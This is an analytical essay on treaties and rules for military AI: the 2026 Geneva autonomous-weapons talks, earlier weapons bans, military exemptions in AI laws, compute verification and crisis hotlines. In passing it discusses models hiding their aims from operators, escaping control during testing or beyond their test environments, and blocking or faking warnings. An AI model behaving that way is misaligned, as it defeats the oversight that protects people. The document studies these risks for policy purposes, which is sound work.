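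Experts in Geneva had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, whose publisher Lex International campaigns for a treaty, considered the experts' report heavily watered down. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in both 2027 and 2028.

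The review conference opened on November 16, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority of the members in favour of binding rules. Løvold describes how the text was then weakened. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. Overnight it became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then simply an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's delegation objected, reportedly saying it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three,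 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The members adopted that version on November 21. They have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and have not settled whether it will be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons international law already forbids and which it allows countries to regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might be seen as falling short, since the secretary-general had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026 (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

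### Whether a failed rehearsal does harm

The talks have given governments some of the skill that Aguirre hoped for. After years of work, diplomats and military officers from many countries now share a definition of autonomy in weapons. The talks have not created an institution that can carry out inspections or led rival powers to give anything up.

A failed attempt at a weapons treaty may also set a precedent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the great powers have a 20% chance of agreeing on limits to advanced AI in time, and that a successful weapons treaty would raise this to 25% while a failed attempt would lower it to 19.5%. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.5 percentage points and the expected loss is 0.45. The attempt is then barely worth making for the practice alone, even though a failure does only a tenth as much harm as a success does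 good. A campaign that will probably fail is therefore worthwhile as practice only if failure would do little harm.

The outcome in Geneva may do little harm to a later agreement on advanced AI, because the consensus rule explains much of that outcome and a new agreement would not have to use it. Negotiators might even learn from Geneva not to give 128 countries a veto. On the other hand, officials who already believe that nobody can regulate military AI can now cite thirteen years of evidence. Russia has also found that it can block a proposal with majority support by objecting to a single verb, and it faced few consequences.

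Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. Landmine campaigners did this after a review conference in 1996 produced only weak restrictions. Canada invited willing countries to agree on a full ban, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Løvold thinks countries serious about autonomous weapons must now look outside the convention too. A treaty made this way might protect civilians, but it would be poor practice for an agreement on advanced AI, because the United States and Russia would presumably stay out, and China might too. The hard part of an agreement on advanced AI is getting the United States and China to trust each other's compliance, and 163 votes at the UN do not help much with that when the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, votes no.

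### What earlier weapons bans achieved

Governments have banned several kinds of weapon in the past, with very different results.

| | Biological weapons | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Convention of 1972, in force from 1975 | Protocol of 1995 to the Geneva convention | Ottawa treaty of 1997 |
| What it bans | Developing, making and keeping them | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Using, making, keeping and transferring them |
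| Value to armies | Low: slow, dependent on the weather and dangerous to their own side | Low, with few models in existence | Moderate to high for defending a border |
| Checks | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council | None | Members report on themselves, and campaigners monitor them |
| Main military powers | Joined | Joined | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |
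| Result | Most members seem to have complied, but the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale | No army is known to have used them widely | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but some have left |

Before the exchange with Aguirre, Bogosian argued that arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security. Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, was then starting work on a research proposal for the US Army, but said this had not affected the argument. The landmine treaty supports Bogosian's view. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were members in peacetime but decided to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian invasion. Russia, which never joined, had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

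The landmine treaty did a lot of good before some countries that felt threatened abandoned it. Countries that faced no invasion gave up their mines, much of the trade stopped, and deaths fell. A treaty can therefore serve humanitarian purposes even if countries abandon it when they feel threatened. An agreement on advanced AI would be much less useful if it failed in the same circumstances, because a country that felt threatened would be the most tempted to rush AI development.

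The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for Aguirre's proposal, since it came from the same convention and the major powers accepted it. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a laser for sale, and the Pentagon was developing a portable one, which it cancelled that autumn. Governments acted before any army depended on the weapon. They also gave up little, because the protocol still lets them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damage people's eyes. Armies did not depend on autonomous weapons either when talks on them began in 2014. The best time for a similar ban on attack drones in general has probably passed, though perhaps not for a ban on the small anti-personnel swarms that Aguirre would ban first.

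### The secret Soviet programme

Aguirre prefers the comparison with biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention is also the treaty with the worst known violation. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and the armed forces secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, in a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

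A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory use much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs could not establish what was happening inside. The best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a weapons laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter only in 1994, when *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military site.

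By then, insiders had disclosed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Western governments had no witness of Pasechnik's rank until at least 14 years after the convention took effect, and the programme continued throughout that time. In the earlier example, if a country cheated for that long, its gain would take another seven years to disappear.

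Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspections, so he believed for years in a rival programme that did not exist, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that production had stopped. Visits do not always work so well. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to open sites to each other, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

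Governments learned something from the weakness of the biological weapons convention. The chemical weapons treaty they signed in 1993 has a permanent body of inspectors, who have since confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining. Negotiators also tried to add inspections to the biological convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. This record supports Aguirre's claim that governments learn from treaties how to write better ones, but the learning took two decades, and governments didn't always apply it.

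### What would carry over to advanced AI

People who worked on one weapons agreement have used the same skills on later agreements about similar subjects. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against landmines, worked on the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, and then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. American and Soviet officials learned to inspect each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and used similar methods for long-range ones in 1991. In each case, though, the new subject was another weapon.

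An agreement on advanced AI would involve different people from a weapons treaty. Armies own weapons, but companies build the leading AI models and would have to open their laboratories or data centres. Some critics of the rehearsal argument thought from the start that the first AGI might well be built for science or commerce. Aguirre agreed that weapons diplomacy would then be less relevant and bodies like the OECD more so, but wanted to prepare for both possibilities. Since then, companies have moved far ahead of armed forces in building general-purpose models. However, governments now test those models before release, and the NSA has begun to influence companies' choice of research. National security officials would probably take part on both sides of any negotiation, so experience of negotiating with each other on military AI could still help them.

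The rules would also restrict different things. Most proposals for autonomous weapons restrict how armies use them, which depends on software that inspectors cannot see. Rules on advanced AI might instead limit computing power, which requires data centres that are much harder to hide, so techniques for checking one would be of little use for checking the other. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match because it bans development as well as use, and because the same laboratory can do harmless or forbidden work, but it failed to catch its biggest violator.

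Countries would also be more tempted to cheat on an agreement on advanced AI than on a weapons treaty. A country that secretly keeps anthrax gains a limited advantage, and its rivals can respond when they discover it. If a country secretly built AI that gave it a decisive lead, its rivals might never be able to punish it. Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to comply with a treaty, and that reason would then no longer apply. An agreement on advanced AI would have to detect cheating within months, and no weapons treaty in the table has come close to that speed.

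The breadth of advanced AI's uses makes restraint even harder. Bogosian pointed out that AGI would have so many applications that limits on one or two of them would make little difference to a country's interest in having it. A government that agrees to give up blinding lasers loses almost nothing, and its agreement does not commit it to accepting limits on advanced AI, which might deprive it of medicines, economic growth and intelligence.

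The United States and China have also begun to discuss advanced AI without first agreeing on limits for autonomous weapons. They agreed to set up their channel on AI safety a month before the United States voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons, and reached their Shenzhen understanding in the same month that American diplomats helped to weaken the mandate in Geneva. This weakens the claim that agreement on weapons has to come first, although governments may just find it easier to make vague promises to one rival than to accept binding rules with 127 other countries. The US-China channel could be better practice than Geneva if the two governments used it for something they could check, such as warning each other about accidents with military AI.

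### The cost in attention and goodwill

Some critics fear that a weapons treaty would leave governments and companies less willing to accept the AI rules that matter most. Aguirre expects the opposite, because each agreement provides mechanisms and a precedent for the next. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties fit Aguirre's view, but both came from much the same group of governments, which had little to lose by agreeing again.

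Negotiating weapons treaties probably takes little of diplomats' time away from advanced AI. Schialer's timetable required 15 days a year from officials who work on disarmament anyway and would not otherwise be negotiating about data centres. It takes more time away from advanced AI for the few AI experts whom ministers listen to, and for groups like the Future of Life Institute that campaign on both subjects.

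Campaigners can also lose the goodwill of armed forces. Aguirre had heard the argument that opposing autonomous weapons would antagonise the US military and reduce safety advocates' influence on other questions. Aguirre called this misguided, arguing that agreements on such weapons would make the United States safer and that its government contains many people with different interests. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes the worry harder to dismiss, although that dispute was about a supplier's contract, which an advocacy group would not have.

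Bogosian argued that campaigns against autonomous weapons may persuade only one side to hold back, because they have mostly taken place in the United States and other democracies. In this view, a government that has publicly sworn off a weapon also has less to offer a rival in exchange for restraint. Aguirre replied that a country has to be willing to give up a weapon before it can agree with others to do so. Both can be right if the campaign asks for a mutual limit and does not press its own government to disarm first.

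AI researchers' credibility may be the most valuable thing at stake, because if they exaggerate the danger from drones, officials may not believe them later about misaligned AI. In 2020 Bogosian noted that, three years after the film *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones. Aguirre compared the film to *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about a nuclear war that also never happened, and pointed to Turkey's Kargu attack drone as evidence that the technology was coming. The war in Ukraine has since made the warning look less far-fetched, although swarms that hunt civilians by themselves are still fiction. This has given some credibility to researchers who warned about cheap attack drones in general, but not yet to those who predicted the film's version.

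Aguirre would choose a treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons if only one were possible, but doubts that anyone faces that choice. Governments as a whole may be able to pursue both, but a foreign minister who has twenty minutes to discuss AI with a Chinese counterpart has to choose which one to prioritize.

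## Safety rules for advanced AI that cover the armed forces

Most safety rules for AI leave out the armed forces, so a minister who spent those twenty minutes on advanced AI would still have to bring them up. Rules that covered everyone would leave nowhere to build a dangerous system unsupervised, and might therefore lower both D and F. How much they would add to civilian rules depends on what an exempt army could build or run. It also depends on whether governments could check one another's armies, since no government will accept limits that it alone obeys.

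### What the exemptions leave out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a company does the work. *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, gives two reasons for it: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI. The second reason is sound for questions such as whom a drone may attack, but international law has almost no rules on how to train a model. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but a language model that planned supply runs and deceived the staff who carried them out would probably not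 count as a weapon.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A company that sells the same planning system to an air force and an airline must comply with the Act, though the air force's own use is exempt. If the police borrow a system built for the army, they must make sure it complies. But an army that buys and adapts a civilian product has no duties under the Act.

The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models on which companies build those systems. A developer that sells a model in Europe therefore keeps those duties even if some of its customers are armies. The duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, so they would probably not cover a model that a ministry trained solely for its own use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws and earlier court rulings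 may limit the exception, and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. That uncertainty is likely to matter more to police and intelligence agencies than to armies.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a human rights treaty, does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An advanced model could escape control while its developer is still testing it, so the research exclusion matters for companies as well as governments.

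In the United States, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor should also check them, and a board committee should receive the results. The companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.

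The armed forces made no commitments in the accord. Of the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino mentions no exception for models that run on military networks, but in practice an auditor without a security clearance could not examine them there.

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, but it might not apply to the Pentagon. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and does not mention the armed forces. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, and the Supreme Court relied on that presumption in 2019 when it stopped the Postal Service from using a procedure for challenging patents. "Entity" may be broad enough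 to include a government department, but the penalties, which are the "corporate death penalty" for entities and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, fit companies better. The bill would also create an agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting "unauthorized cyberattacks", but a military command could argue that its own cyberattacks were authorised.

One sentence naming the Department of Defense would remove the doubt about whether the ban covers the armed forces. The sponsors also want the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that left the American armed forces free to build superintelligence, so the sponsors have a practical reason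 to add the sentence.

### Two identical models

Suppose that a company and a defence ministry train identical models, using the same data, methods and number of chips, and that there is a 10% chance that these models hide their aims from their operators. A civilian safety rule requires the company, but not the ministry, to test for this before release. If the tests catch half of such models, the chance that the company releases a dangerous one falls from 10% to 5%. But D, the probability that somebody builds one, stays at 10%, because whenever the company's model is dangerous, the ministry has the same model and doesn't have to test it.

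The company could restore the benefit by telling the ministry what it found. If the ministry then fixed or scrapped its own copy, D would fall to 5%. Sharing the findings would be fairly easy, since secrecy stops findings from leaving a classified programme more than it stops them from entering. But the ministry would have to act on bad news about a system it may badly want.

If the two models are different and go wrong independently, the exemption does less damage, removing about half of the rule's benefit. The chance that at least one model is dangerous is 19% with no rule, 14.5% if the rule covers only the company, and just under 10% if it covers both.

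F may differ between the company's copy of the model and the ministry's, even when the two are identical. Millions of people talk to the company's copy, which also uses the internet, while the ministry's may run on an isolated network behind armed guards. But the ministry may connect its copy to weapons, and officers will be reluctant to switch it off during a war.

A ban that exempts the defence ministry could still lower the risk. If five companies each had a 4% chance of building a dangerous system, and a less careful ministry had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such system would be 27%. A ban that stopped all five companies would reduce it to the ministry's 10%. This assumes the ministry carries on as before, but it might hire the companies' researchers, take over their chips and make several attempts in secret. Foreign governments would also learn that the American armed forces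 had a monopoly on superintelligence research, which would give them a very strong reason to start their own programmes.

No army appears to have trained a model that rivals the best commercial ones. The Pentagon buys commercial models, and its agreements with the eight companies put advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). So for now, military exemptions mostly affect how armies use models that companies have already tested. The exemptions would matter more if civilian rules became strict, because developers would then gain more by moving their work into a defense ministry.

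### Verifying limits when an army is the developer

Governments that agreed to safety rules for their armies' AI would want proof of compliance, and much of it would have to come from military sites closed to foreigners. Inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. They told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI has no equivalent measurement. Two models with opposite aims can be files of exactly the same size, and the methods for working out a model's aims from its weights are too immature for rival governments to accept the result. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would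 catastrophically escalate a war.

Researchers therefore focus on what developers need to train a model, mainly huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, so governments could compare sales records with the chips that each country declares. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres to check that the chips were still there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment at nuclear facilities.

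Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the same model, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions on its own. The draft treaty would therefore limit how fast data can pass between chips, which would obstruct large training runs but allow ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such limits promising, partly because they seem harder to fool than other measurements of chips. It also warns that a government could disguise training as ordinary use, or split a training run among several innocent-looking data centres. Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of that training attempting tasks.

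Even a small error in the chip count would leave room to cheat. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and 100 days to train, or ten million chip-days, and that a country owns a million chips. If the records are accurate to within 2%, its army could hide 20,000 chips and train the model in 500 days. Other countries would have that long to find the site, or only 250 days if better methods halve the computing power that training requires.

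*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to find a hidden site. Infrared satellite images can help reveal a data centre, suppliers' documents may list equipment for an undeclared building, and inspectors can look for secret rooms during construction. These methods would work better against a company than against an army, which has closed bases, its own power supplies and staff who face prison for talking.

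An army could even put its chips in an underwater data centre. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), seabed microphones could in principle hear one, depending on the local geography and how hard the government tries to hide it. Satellites could also watch shipyards and look for vessels that switch off their tracking signals while installing the data centre. A government that closed the area to fishing boats or refused to allow the microphones would attract suspicion. But navies already close stretches of sea to protect their submarines, so such behaviour would seldom prove that a government was hiding a data centre.

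For sensitive sites, the draft treaty suggests more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Many armies would refuse even that, some with good reason. As Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge, an inspection can reveal a weakness that an enemy then exploits. It might be easier to let each army keep one site that no foreigner enters and limit the number of chips allowed in. Training the model in the example on 5,000 chips would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Inspectors would still have to make sure that each army had only one such site.

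Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power for military AI alone, which would spare civilian developers. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis looks doubtful for drones, whose software runs on small chips. A limit on armies alone would also leave a gap for general-purpose models, because a company could train one in an ordinary data centre and give the defence ministry a copy.

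Simmons-Edler and colleagues would choose military systems for extra oversight based on what the systems do. A system would qualify if it depends on machine learning that brings risks such as unpredictable escalation or drift after deployment, and if it helps to select targets or use force, even if it only gives advice. These criteria would cover the decision-support software that a weapons treaty could miss. But they would not cover the ministry's model in the thought experiment until somebody connected it to targeting, and a misaligned model could do harm before then.

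Some strategists would rely on threats where inspection fails. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat covers military projects too and requires no treaty. However, each government must discover the other's project in time, which is also the problem inspectors face, and an attack on a military data centre could start a war.

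### A peace treaty to constrain superintelligence

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to constrain the risk of war from a militarised artificial superintelligence* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a peace treaty among all states to address the reason for building military AI. The treaty is intended to reduce two dangers. A state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or the superintelligence might fight for itself.

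Carayannis and Draper's treaty could reduce the first danger if states trusted it. Governments that no longer expected war would have less reason to rush or to connect their most capable systems to weapons. But most major powers renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the Second World War began 11 years later. The UN Charter has prohibited the use of force since 1945, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and Russia still invaded Ukraine. The new treaty would need enforcement that those agreements lacked, and a state with a superintelligence would be harder to punish than any before it.

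The treaty would probably not restrain a superintelligence that fought for itself, because a misaligned system would have made no promise and may not care about promises made by others. A more peaceful world might contain fewer weapons for it to seize, but only if countries disarmed, which a promise not to fight does not guarantee. The treaty also needs the signatures of countries that are now at war, so they will probably not sign it before advanced AI is developed.

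### Summits, hotlines and other modest measures

Several smaller measures don't require an army to give up a weapon or open a data centre.

| Measure | How it could lower the risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Summits on responsible military AI | Armies learn to test and supervise their systems better (F). | None |
| Political declaration of 2023 | Armies keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves (F). | None |
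| Crisis hotlines | Governments stop an accident from becoming a war, or warn each other about an escaped system (F and H). | Sometimes a formal agreement, but nobody has to answer |
| Circuit breakers | Automated forces pause before a clash grows (H). | None so far |
| Incident sharing | Developers learn of failures and correct later models (D and F). | Some duties for companies, hardly any for armies |
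| Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Officials plan for systems more capable than today's (F). | A statute, which requires only study |

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits began in The Hague in 2023. China endorsed the first declaration but not the second, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to CIGI. Neither the United States nor China, which together build nearly all of the most capable models, was among them. The countries that signed could still agree on common tests and require them of any company that wants to sell to their armies, which might influence American suppliers a little.

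The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It says armies should be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it, which is directly relevant to loss of control. The declaration has no inspections or compulsory reports, so nobody can tell whether any army has changed a system because of it. The Pentagon has since halved its operational testing office, which suggests that the declaration did not restrain even the United States.

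Hotlines have a longer record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Hotlines with China have a worse record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel on AI safety that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could carry warnings about AI accidents, as long as both sides answer it.

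AI also makes such calls harder. A general can explain that a pilot misread a map, but may be unable to explain why a neural network opened fire, and cannot promise that it won't happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore think that rivals should agree on how to communicate about such accidents before they deploy autonomous weapons. A government that had lost control of a system would find the call even more awkward, because it would have to admit that it no longer commanded its own weapons. The line would also have to be separate from any network the system could reach, because a misaligned system might otherwise block the warning or send a false one.

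In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of "flash wars", in which automated forces respond to each other too fast for people to intervene. He considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, but has proposed circuit breakers, named after the rules that halt trading when share prices move too violently. A stock exchange can enforce such rules because it has authority over all its traders, but Scharre conceded that nobody can impose a pause in a war.

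Each army would therefore have to build the breaker into its own systems. If two border systems each take two seconds to answer incoming fire with twice as many shots, the tenth reply, twenty seconds after one stray shot, is 1,024 shots. If both systems stop after the third reply and wait for an officer, the last reply is eight shots. In this example a breaker on one side is enough, because the other system then has nothing to answer. Commanders would worry, though, that the enemy might keep shooting during the pause.

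Rivals have a common interest in keeping people in charge. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that a country might sensibly insist that its adversary do so, because it has more to fear from the adversary's machines than from the adversary's officers. A safeguard works against a misaligned system only if the system cannot remove it, so a lock on the ammunition that an officer has to open by hand would be safer than a restriction written in software.

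Navies offer the best precedent for sharing information about incidents. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships, even during the worst periods of the Cold War. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), but no great powers have adopted one. Such an agreement would probably help prevent accidental battles, but researchers would learn about misalignment from it only if armies also reported failures of general-purpose models, including failures that staff caught before anyone got hurt.

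Incident reporting has moved faster for civilian AI than for military AI. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. An army whose model did the same on a classified network would have no comparable public duty to disclose it.

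The US defence act for 2026 requires a Pentagon committee on advanced AI to study systems more capable than today's, including AGI, and propose how the department should adopt and oversee them. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. The committee cannot restrict anything itself, but it could recommend that any advanced model the Pentagon trains meet the same safety rules as a company's. Congress could then end the Pentagon's exemption from those rules in American law without waiting for a treaty.
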